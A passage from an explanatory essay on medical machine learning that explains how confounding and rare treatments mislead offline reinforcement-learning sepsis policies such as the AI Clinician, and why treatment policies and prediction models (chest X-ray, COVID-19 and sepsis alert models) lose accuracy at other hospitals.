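Here *r* is the reward that follows treatment *a* in state *s*, and *s′* is the patient's next state. The maximum is the highest estimated value of any treatment in that next state. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The learner estimates the average, E, from recorded patients who were in state *s* and received treatment *a*. It applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. When the only reward comes at the end, as in the AI Clinician, every earlier value depends on the values that come after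 it.

Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide whether each sepsis patient gets more fluid or less. Patients who get more fluid become stable, and 68% of them survive. Those who get less develop low blood pressure, and doctors must then decide whether to give a vasopressor.

Half of the patients with low blood pressure are severely ill in a way that the records do not show. The drug raises survival from 40% to 45% in severe cases and from 80% to 85% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. With survival scored as +100, death as −100 and γ set to 1, the values at the second decision are as follows:

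| Treatment for low blood pressure | Survival in the records | Value learned | Survival if all patients received it | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 53% | 6 | 65% | 30 |
| No vasopressor | 72% | 44 | 60% | 20 |

The algorithm wrongly ranks withholding the drug above giving it, because most of the untreated patients were mild cases. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the two hospitals, with severity in place of the hospital.

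The error then affects the first decision. The equation assigns a value of 44 to giving less fluid, the highest value available in the low-pressure state, and a value of 36 to giving more fluid, based on its 68% survival. The learned policy therefore gives less fluid and then no vasopressor, and 60% of patients survive, compared with the 68% who would have survived with more fluid.

Doctors had made the fluid decision by tossing a coin, so an analyst who examined that decision on its own would find no confounding. The error came entirely from the later decision.

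Discounting does little to stop an error from spreading to earlier steps. At each step back, the error is multiplied by γ and by the chance that the patient reaches the affected state. The AI Clinician's records have up to 20 blocks. With γ at 0.99, the value Ren and Liao used, an error in the last block would keep 83% of its size in the first block if patients were certain to reach that state.

### Rare treatments with lucky outcomes

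The maximum in the equation causes another problem, even without confounding. Suppose a state has ten possible treatments, each given to six patients, and 70% of patients survive on any of them. The chance that at least one treatment has no deaths is about 71%. The learner would then choose that treatment and give it a value of 100, although its true value is 40. The error would also inflate the values of earlier decisions that lead to this state.

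In ordinary reinforcement learning, the software would try the treatment and lower its estimate of the treatment's benefit when patients died. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this correction is impossible when the software can learn only from stored data.

Ji and colleagues found a clear example in their copy of the AI Clinician. One state, in which most measurements were normal, appeared 632 times in the training data. Clinicians most often gave about 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. They did this 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The policy instead recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor, which clinicians had given only six times. All six patients survived.

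Six survivors out of six are very weak evidence that the rare treatment is better. If it had the same 92% survival as the common one, there would still be a 60% chance of all six surviving. The AI Clinician excluded treatments used fewer than five times in a state, so six uses were enough for this one to be included.

One patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments, and scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy would have restarted both at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid overload.

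The pattern was common. The researchers examined the 100 states in which clinicians least often chose the recommended treatment. On average, that treatment was recorded 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. In 99 of the 100 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. These states made up about a quarter of the training data.

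The counts show that the policy favoured rare treatments, but the cause is less certain. Ji and colleagues say the high vasopressor doses may be linked to small samples. Unrecorded differences between patients could also have contributed.

They traced another false link to the preparation of the data. The AI Clinician's code cut each record off after 20 four-hour blocks and attached the patient's 90-day outcome there. A survivor still on a vasopressor at that point therefore appeared to leave intensive care at once. In the simulations that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally take patients off the drug and monitor them before discharge. The cut-off probably explains only part of the gap, because four-hour blocks can also hide when a drug is stopped.

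### What conservative methods can fix

Conservative methods try to keep a learner from relying on value estimates for treatments with little data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls errors in estimating the value of actions missing from the data "extrapolation error," and introduces a method called batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). As *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains, BCQ builds a model of the recorded actions and uses it to rule out unseen ones. The learner then takes the maximum estimated value over only the treatments that clinicians might plausibly have given.

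Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, allows every treatment but adds a penalty during training:

α (E<sub>μ</sub>[Q(s, a)] − E<sub>b</sub>[Q(s, a)])

The first average is over treatments that the learner currently favours, and the second is over treatments that clinicians gave. Training keeps the penalty small by lowering the values of the favoured treatments and raising those of the treatments clinicians gave. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

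For a single decision, this penalty lowers the value of a policy that always chooses a given treatment by α(1/*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of cases in which clinicians used that treatment. In the state from Ji and colleagues' study, the reduction would be about 104α for the rare treatment and 3α for the common one. Even a weak penalty would therefore make the rare treatment much less attractive.

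The penalty does not correct the false link in the invented example. Doctors gave the vasopressor to half of the patients with low blood pressure, so giving and withholding it would both lose exactly α, and withholding it would still look better by 38 points. BCQ would not help either, because both options are common in the records.

More records would not solve the problem. CQL is mathematically guaranteed not to overestimate a policy's value if α is large enough. Kumar and colleagues derive this guarantee by allowing for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of patients grows, so the required α shrinks too. With unlimited data, the guarantee would require almost no penalty, and CQL would base its value estimates on the confounded averages with almost no correction.

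Conservative methods also keep a policy close to recorded practice, the source of the false link. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats this closeness as a benefit because it keeps recommendations in line with accepted medical practice. It does protect patients from untested doses. But if doctors often withdraw treatment from dying patients, the records contain many examples of withdrawal, and a conservative method would not rule it out.

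For this reason, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats scarce data and confounding as separate problems that need different remedies. Liao and colleagues make the same distinction and add a third problem, differences between the place that supplied the data and the place that uses the policy.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, tested what hidden confounders do to conservative methods. They used a public dataset of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and trained policies for fluids and vasopressors. They then hid up to 14 variables that had influenced the doctors' choices, including age, weight and several diagnoses. Because they still had the hidden variables, they could use them when estimating how well each policy would perform:

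| Method | Score with nothing hidden | Score with 14 variables hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Copying clinicians | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| BCQ | 62.6 | 54.6 |
| CQL | 68.2 | 59.3 |

With full information, CQL scored about three points higher than copying, but it lost that advantage when the researchers hid 14 variables. The source of the confounding is known because the researchers created it. However, hiding variables also leaves a policy with less information for choosing treatments, so confounding does not account for the whole drop. Copying, which does not estimate outcomes, lost 5.8 points, while CQL lost 8.9.

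Pace and colleagues also used a sepsis simulator in which the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes but the learner did not. They built several models that all fitted the data but made different assumptions about the hidden factor. Adding more simulated patients did not make these models agree on the value of treatments.

### Withholding treatment from the sickest

Confounding may also teach a value learner to avoid treating very sick patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made this criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients in MIMIC-III, using one-hour time blocks instead of four-hour ones. All of these patients had received both fluid and vasopressors, and 40% died.

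Researchers published a chart of one patient whose average blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 millimetres of mercury for much of a 15-hour period. Their policy recommended no treatment during that time. The researchers thought the software had learned to avoid treatment because treated patients often died, although those patients died because they were so ill.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had built a different model, using only patients who needed both drugs, and had "cherry-picked" one case. The patient's real doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours while raising the vasopressor dose little or not at all, which suggests that the record left something out. Komorowski and colleagues added that the AI Clinician itself recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

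The reply is right that one chart from a different model proves little about the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues inferred the link between treatment and death but did not test it. However, the AI Clinician's higher average dose does not rule out the fault. In Ji and colleagues' copy of the AI Clinician, the policy often recommended vasopressors in states where doctors usually gave none. A policy could recommend extra vasopressor for such patients and still recommend too little for the sickest.

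Confounding and chance can also combine to produce a bad treatment rule. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes this problem, citing a critique by Jeter and colleagues. Many severely ill patients die whatever doctors do, so the usual treatments get low estimated values. The estimate for a rare treatment is less certain and may be high by chance. If it is, the algorithm recommends that treatment over standard care, which could be dangerous.

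### Whether doses help to predict the course of sepsis

Park and colleagues also asked whether the records contain enough information to compare treatments. If doctors treat similar patients differently and the difference matters, knowing the doses should help to predict how ill the patients become. Using hourly data on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital eICU database, they trained 81 models to predict changes in three standard measures of severity over 6, 12 and 18 hours. Each model received the patient's state, the doses that followed, or both.

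They then tested each model with the true doses, with all doses set to zero, and with real doses shuffled at random between cases. The error hardly changed, varying by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the measures and 0.1 for the third. Models trained without any doses did about as well as those trained with them.

Park and colleagues trained models to predict the doses from the patient's state, but the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. Similar patients therefore received different doses, so the doses were not redundant, yet these differences were barely reflected in the severity scores. The researchers suggest that unrecorded features of the patients, or chance, may explain more of the differences in outcome. They did not show this, and they accept that their models may have failed to make good use of the doses.

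The finding suggests that any real differences between the doses doctors chose are hard to detect in these records. Fluids and vasopressors may still have an effect, since many doses may work about equally well for a given patient, and severity over 18 hours is not the same as survival to 90 days. A value learner still has to rank the doses, and even a modest hidden difference between patients could determine which dose it ranks highest.

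## What changes when the policy moves to another hospital

A policy that harms patients at a new hospital may have been wrong at the source hospital too, or it may be wrong only at the new one. In the invented sepsis example, the policy of withholding vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure was already wrong at the source hospital. Vasopressors helped in both severe and mild cases, so withholding them leads to more deaths at any hospital where they work the same way, regardless of its mix of patients.

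A policy that was right for the hospital where it was learned goes wrong at another only if the two hospitals differ. They can differ in their mix of patients, their clinicians' habits, what staff measure and how, what a recorded feature stands for, and how well the treatment works. Most mathematical guarantees for learned policies cover none of these differences because, as Mandal (2026) points out in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, most of the theory judges a policy on the same population that supplied the data.

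### The mix of patients

Suppose a policy gives treatment π(x) to patients with recorded characteristics *x*. Its overall mortality at a hospital is

Σ<sub>x</sub> P(death | do(π(x)), x) P(x)

The notation do(*a*) means that every patient of kind *x* receives treatment *a*, not just those doctors chose for it. The first term is therefore the death rate for these patients under the policy, and P(*x*) is their share of the hospital's patients.

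A hospital with older or sicker patients has different shares of each kind of patient. But if the policy already picks the treatment with the lowest death rate for every kind, each term in the sum is as small as it can be, so a change in the shares alone cannot make another policy better. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, make the same point about choosing between two treatments.

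The argument fails for policies that must treat different kinds of patients alike. A simple rule with a single cut-off can't be ideal for all of them, and the best cut-off depends on which patients are most common. The AI Clinician has the same limitation because it recommends one treatment for everyone in the same state. If a state includes both mild and severe cases, the best single dose depends on how many there are of each.

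The best policy can stay the same at another hospital while its benefit changes. *Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes* (2023) proves that standard methods still find the best rule after a change in patient mix, as long as that rule is among those the software can choose. However, they misjudge its benefit. For example, if a drug works only in severe illness, treating the severe cases is right everywhere, but it saves fewer lives per hundred patients where fewer are severely ill.

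The new hospital may also have kinds of patients that the source hospital never saw, and the policy's recommendations for them are guesses. Mo and colleagues assume there are no such patients. Zhao notes that once a policy changes treatment, patients may also reach conditions that were rare in the records, so a policy that transfers well at first can later become unreliable. A policy that departs further from past practice has more recommendations that are untested.

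### Clinicians' habits

The Pennsylvania units differed widely in how often they gave early steroids, but that difference alone does not change what steroids do to a patient. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, prove that an analyst can ignore differences in who tends to receive a treatment when carrying its effect from one population to another.

Their proof assumes that the effect was measured in an experiment, where randomisation removes the influence of local habits. Treatments in hospital records were not randomised, so local habits can distort the measured effect. If habits at the source hospital created a false link, as in the example of the two hospitals, the policy was already wrong there, and the same error remains when it is used elsewhere.

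Habits at the target hospital can also change a treatment's effect, because a policy usually controls only part of a patient's care. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, point out that an estimated treatment effect often averages over the care that usually follows in the source setting. Giving less fluid may be safe at a hospital where doctors quickly add a vasopressor if blood pressure drops, but dangerous at one where they wait.

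### What staff measure and how

A policy can also fail because the new hospital records the same patient differently. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to move TREWScore, a warning score trained on an earlier release of the Boston database, to a university hospital in Utrecht. TREWScore only predicts septic shock, but a treatment policy needs the same kinds of input.

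The team looked for all 54 measurements used in training. Of these, 31 were readily available and seven needed a change of units. The team calculated another 14 from other data and extracted one from written notes. They could not reproduce the last, the time since the first organ failure, because the original paper had not defined it clearly. Some of the data also came too late. Utrecht had no stored American-style diagnosis codes, and doctors had up to 24 hours after admission to enter the substitutes. The team decided not to test the score on their patients.

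Such differences harm a policy by assigning patients to the wrong state. Unit errors are usually easy to spot, because a creatinine level of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 in micromoles per litre. Other differences are less obvious. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues could not tell which form of bilirubin, a marker of liver function, the Boston laboratory had measured. Utrecht also recorded vital signs more often than Boston. If software keeps the lowest blood pressure in each four-hour block, more frequent readings will tend to produce a lower minimum and make the same patient look sicker.

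Careful conversion can repair many of these faults, because the treatment still works the same way in the same patient.

### What a recorded feature stands for

Conversion does not help when two hospitals use the same code for different patients. The Utrecht team used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in the Boston data and found it in 31.9% of intensive-care stays. In Utrecht, where clinicians assessed patients for sepsis every day, the figure was 14.2%. The team suspected that the codes overstated sepsis in Boston. Part of the gap may be real, since the two units admit different patients, but "sepsis" probably did not mean quite the same thing in both databases.

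An invented example shows how a policy that lowers mortality at one hospital can raise it at another. A drug cuts mortality from 20% to 10% in early disease but raises it from 40% to 50% in late disease. The records omit the stage of disease but flag a comorbidity, and the policy gives the drug to every flagged patient. At the source hospital, 90% of flagged patients have early disease. At the target hospital, only 30% do, perhaps because staff there record the comorbidity only once it causes problems.

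| Flagged patients | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share with early disease | 90% | 30% |
| Deaths if none receive the drug | 22% | 34% |
| Deaths if all receive the drug | 14% | 38% |
| Deaths if only early cases receive the drug | 13% | 31% |

At the source hospital, mortality is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% without the drug and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% with it, so the policy saves eight lives per hundred flagged patients. At the target hospital, the same calculation gives 34% without the drug and 38% with it, so the policy causes four more deaths per hundred. The drug lowers overall mortality only if more than half of the flagged patients have early disease.

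The developers may have analysed their data correctly. A perfect randomised trial at the source hospital would also have supported giving the drug to flagged patients, and a larger trial would have supported it more strongly. The policy harms the one flagged patient in ten who has late disease, but nobody could identify those patients from the flag alone.

If the records included disease stage, a policy could treat only early disease, which is the best policy at both hospitals even though their patients differ (last row of the table). The flag policy fails because it depends on the mix of stages, which the records do not show.

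### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability assumes experiments in the source population and observations in both populations. In the simplest case, the transport formula then gives the outcome in the target population:

P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(y | do(a), x) P\*(x)

The star marks the target hospital. The formula takes the outcomes of treatment for each kind of patient from the source hospital and weights them by how common those patients are at the target hospital. It needs no outcomes from the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. The analyst averages the effects measured in each Los Angeles age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

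If *x* is the stage of disease, the formula gives the correct mortality in the drug example. At the source hospital, the death rate on the drug is 10% in early disease and 50% in late disease. At the target hospital, 30% of patients have early disease and 70% have late disease. The predicted mortality there is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38% with the drug and 34% without it.

If *x* is the flag, the formula fails. All the patients in question have the flag, so there is nothing to reweight, and the formula returns the source hospital's figures of 14% and 22%. It predicts that the drug will reduce deaths by eight per hundred patients, when the drug will increase them by four.

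The missing variable is stage. The death rate among flagged patients is itself an average over stages:

P(y | do(a), flag) = Σ<sub>stage</sub> P(y | do(a), stage) P(stage | flag)

The last term is 90% early at one hospital and 30% at the other, so the average from one does not apply to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which a study in one city records people's language skills but not their age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills at a different age than people in the study's city, people with the same score in the two cities may respond differently to treatment, because the response depends on age rather than language skills.

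### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to decide whether the formula applies. The analyst starts with an ordinary causal diagram and adds an S node pointing to each variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable arises in the same way in both. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* explains that if the diagram has no S nodes, a valid effect estimate from one population applies to the other without adjustment.

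The formula holds if the recorded characteristics *x*, measured before treatment, block every path from S to the outcome once the analyst removes all arrows into the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set of characteristics S-admissible. For someone who knows a patient's characteristics and sets the treatment, knowing the patient's hospital must not improve the prediction of the outcome. Removing the arrows into the treatment also makes prescribing habits irrelevant.

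In the drug example, stage has arrows to death and to the flag, and the drug has an arrow to death. If the target hospital differs only in receiving more patients with late disease, S points to stage, and the path runs from S through stage to death. Knowing the stage blocks this path. The flag is an imperfect sign of stage, so knowing only the flag leaves the path open.

The hospitals might instead have identical patients but assign the flag differently. S then points to the flag, which is a collider because stage points to it too. The path from S to death is closed unless the analyst groups patients by flag.

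Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, half with early disease and half with late. The source hospital flags 450 early cases and 50 late ones, and the target hospital flags 150 early and 350 late. At either hospital, giving the drug to everyone would prevent 50 deaths among early cases and cause 50 among late ones, so its average effect on deaths is zero at both. But giving it only to flagged patients prevents a net 40 deaths at the source hospital and causes a net 20 at the target. A policy for using a drug can therefore fail at a second hospital even when the drug has the same average effect at both.

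If the records omit the stage, they cannot show which diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example involving language skills and age, in which the same data fit two causal explanations that require different formulas. To choose between the diagrams, someone has to find out how each hospital assigns the flag.

Adamson and colleagues list four conditions for transporting a treatment effect from one population to another. The original estimate must be valid, which hospital records do not guarantee. The analyst must measure every characteristic that changes the treatment's effect and differs between the populations. Every relevant kind of target patient must appear in the source data. Patients in one population must not affect outcomes in the other, and outcomes must be measured the same way in both. They advise against transporting the effect if these conditions are implausible. Liao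 and colleagues have built learning algorithms for cases where the source records also omit confounders.

The list of characteristics can be shorter if the aim is to estimate the difference in mortality with and without a drug, because the analyst can ignore those that raise both death rates by the same number of percentage points. Two hospitals may therefore need the same policy even if one has much higher mortality.

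### Differences in the treatment's effect

Sometimes a treatment works differently because of the hospital. On a selection diagram, S then points directly to the outcome, and adjusting for information about the patient cannot block that path.

Sepsis protocols may be an example. An early trial of 263 patients at one US emergency department tested a protocol of large volumes of fluid, then drugs, to reach set targets. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* lists mortality of 44.3% under the protocol and 56.9% under usual care. International guidelines adopted the approach.

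*Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) tested a simpler protocol of fluid, vasopressors and blood transfusion at a hospital in Zambia. The researchers randomised adults with sepsis and low blood pressure and analysed 209 of them. In the first six hours, the protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid, compared with 2 litres in the usual-care group. In the protocol group, 48.1% of patients died in hospital, compared with 33.0% in the usual-care group.

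All but one of the patients were on ordinary wards without ventilators. Breathing or oxygen levels worsened in 35.8% of the protocol group and 22.3% of the usual care group. Andrews and colleagues suggest that giving fluid rapidly may have caused it to build up in the lungs, which is more often fatal without a ventilator. In the trials in rich countries, 30% to 70% of patients received mechanical ventilation.

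The trial cannot separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of its patients. The patients' average age was 37, nearly 90% had HIV, and most were malnourished. The treatment also differed, because dopamine was the only vasopressor available and staff judged fluid overload partly by looking at neck veins. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 28 percentage points.

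The original benefit is also uncertain. According to *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock*, three large trials and a combined analysis of 3,723 patients at 138 centres found no reduction in deaths. Chance may explain the first result. Andrews and colleagues offer another possible reason, that usual care in rich countries had come to include early fluid, so the groups differed less. The advantage of a protocol or a learned policy over usual care depends on what that usual care includes.

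*The global burden of sepsis* describes a similar problem with feeding. In a trial in Bangladesh, patients with cerebral malaria who were fed early developed pneumonia from inhaled food or fluid more often than those fed later. Shortages of nurses, intensive-care beds and ventilators may have contributed.

A treatment's effect can also depend on what other treatments patients receive. In 2001, a trial in one surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, used insulin to keep blood sugar within a narrow range. *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients* reports that deaths in the unit fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, but the same researchers found no significant difference when they repeated the study in medical patients, and several later trials were also disappointing. The Leuven patients received more glucose through a drip than patients in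 the other major trials, and *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care* suggests that this might explain the conflicting results. If so, strict insulin treatment might help most where staff give a lot of glucose.

Such explanations are easy to invent after the fact. Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues (2026) discuss two trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack in *When randomization is not enough*. The drugs reduced a combined measure of deaths and complications in Norway and Denmark, but had no significant effect in Spain and Italy. Omerovic and colleagues suggest that closer follow-up in southern Europe left less room for the drugs to help, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The trials also used different drugs and counted different complications, and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the effect may not have differed between the regions.

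If a treatment's effect really differs between two hospitals, no rule based only on the patient can suit both. Suppose that a large volume of fluid lowers mortality from 30% to 25% where ventilators are available and raises it from 30% to 40% where they are not. Two patients with identical measurements then need opposite treatment if one is at each hospital. A policy that recommends fluid leads to ten more deaths per hundred patients at the hospital without ventilators, while a policy that withholds it leads to five more per hundred at the hospital with them.

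*Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) explains that when the same patient characteristics lead to different outcomes at different sites, reweighting the patients cannot correct for the difference. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that when patient management changes, a model may misjudge which patients benefit most, even if the patients are similar. The paper recommends retraining the model or formally analysing whether the model's estimates still apply.

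Developers could add whether a ventilator is available to the policy's inputs. S would then point to the ventilator instead of directly to death, and the transport formula could work again. But if every bed at the source hospital has a ventilator, its records contain no patients who lacked access to one. The developers would need data from other hospitals to learn how fluid affects such patients.

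## What happens to prediction models at other hospitals

Prediction models are easier to check than treatment policies, because the records at a new hospital show what happened to each patient. Testing prediction models is therefore the most direct way to measure how much performance software loses when it moves between hospitals.

Most studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The internal score comes from patients at the source hospital whom the developers kept out of training, and the external score comes from patients elsewhere. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model with a high score can still overstate everyone's risk, or miss most cases because its alarm threshold is wrong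 for the new hospital.

### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They took 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and used the Indiana images only for external testing.

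| Training images | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The score of 0.931 overstated how well the combined model performed at either hospital. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. It scored higher on the mixture because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from the inflated internal score.

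The team trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Radiology staff place a metal marker in the corner of an image to show left and right, and its style differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without the marker. The team divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

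Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models relied on this by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a proxy for pneumonia, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

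A model trained at a single hospital could have the same fault. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the infected patients from the rest. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained one model this way, using 408 positive images from scientific articles and websites and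 112,120 negative images from the NIH hospital. They trained another on images from a single region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer such differences.

DeGrave and colleagues report that both models scored above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Each model lost about half or more of its advantage over guessing.

To find the cause, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. These parts often included the left and right markers, the edges of the image and other areas that radiologists do not use to diagnose COVID-19. When the team put the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had less effect. Moving a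 patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models had just as large a gap. The gap also remained when they counted only positive patients whose X-rays had looked abnormal to a radiologist, so it did not arise merely because some infected patients have normal lungs. According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients.

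Other COVID-19 models kept their accuracy. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes one that scored 0.82 internally and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At the same threshold, it detected 51% of cases internally and 45% to 52% elsewhere. Its internal score was far below 0.99 but was a much better guide to performance at other hospitals.

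The choice of training images probably matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, the check covered only a few kinds of shortcut. One of the three datasets also supplied positive images for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, where pairing them with negatives from elsewhere still produced a large gap.

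### Rankings and thresholds

A model may rank patients well at a new hospital but still give wrong answers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two models on NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The better model's average AUROC fell only slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

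The thresholds transferred much less well. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the share of cases the model detected fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, or one image in 121, although its AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82. A hospital can fix this kind of fault by setting a new threshold using data from its own patients. Otherwise, a rule that starts treatment above a fixed score would leave nearly all patients with oedema untreated.

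Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn doctors about individual errors. Adding information from the maps to the model's confidence barely improved error detection, raising the AUROC by at most 0.011. DeGrave and colleagues had instead used saliency maps to find a pattern across many images, which they then confirmed by editing the images.

The drop in performance also varies elsewhere in radiology. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) reports a chest CT model whose AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.817 at an outside hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, reports smaller drops. Performance fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer model on MRI.

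### Sepsis warnings

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model after the records company Epic Systems released it in 2018. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the best-known external test, published by Wong and colleagues in 2021. The model scored 0.63, well below what earlier reports had suggested. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Scores in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

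One possible cause is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model may have been detecting their suspicion, which depends on local habits. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, mention this as one of several likely faults. Zech and DeGrave used experiments to trace the losses in their X-ray models, but nobody has traced this model's loss to antibiotics in that way.

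Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. Each site had first adjusted the second version using records of its own patients, so the improvement does not show that the new model transfers well. Even with this adjustment, the threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

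Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University's hospitals, is the strongest recent example of a sepsis model that worked elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by another health system, Summa Health. It scored between 0.906 and 0.960. Most of the researchers worked at Duke, so the test was not independent. Many alerts would still be false, since the share of correct alerts, roughly averaged across thresholds, was only 0.177 to 0.252, which is common when few patients have the condition. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, calls such strong results across health systems uncommon.

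*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) combined results for 98 models from 36 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.87. Studies with external validation did not report significantly different AUROCs from studies without it. This is weak evidence that models transfer well, because it compares different models in different studies. The estimated difference is also imprecise. For a model with an average AUROC, it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.03. Only seven of the 36 studies described treatments that could have affected whether patients developed sepsis.

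### Training on several hospitals

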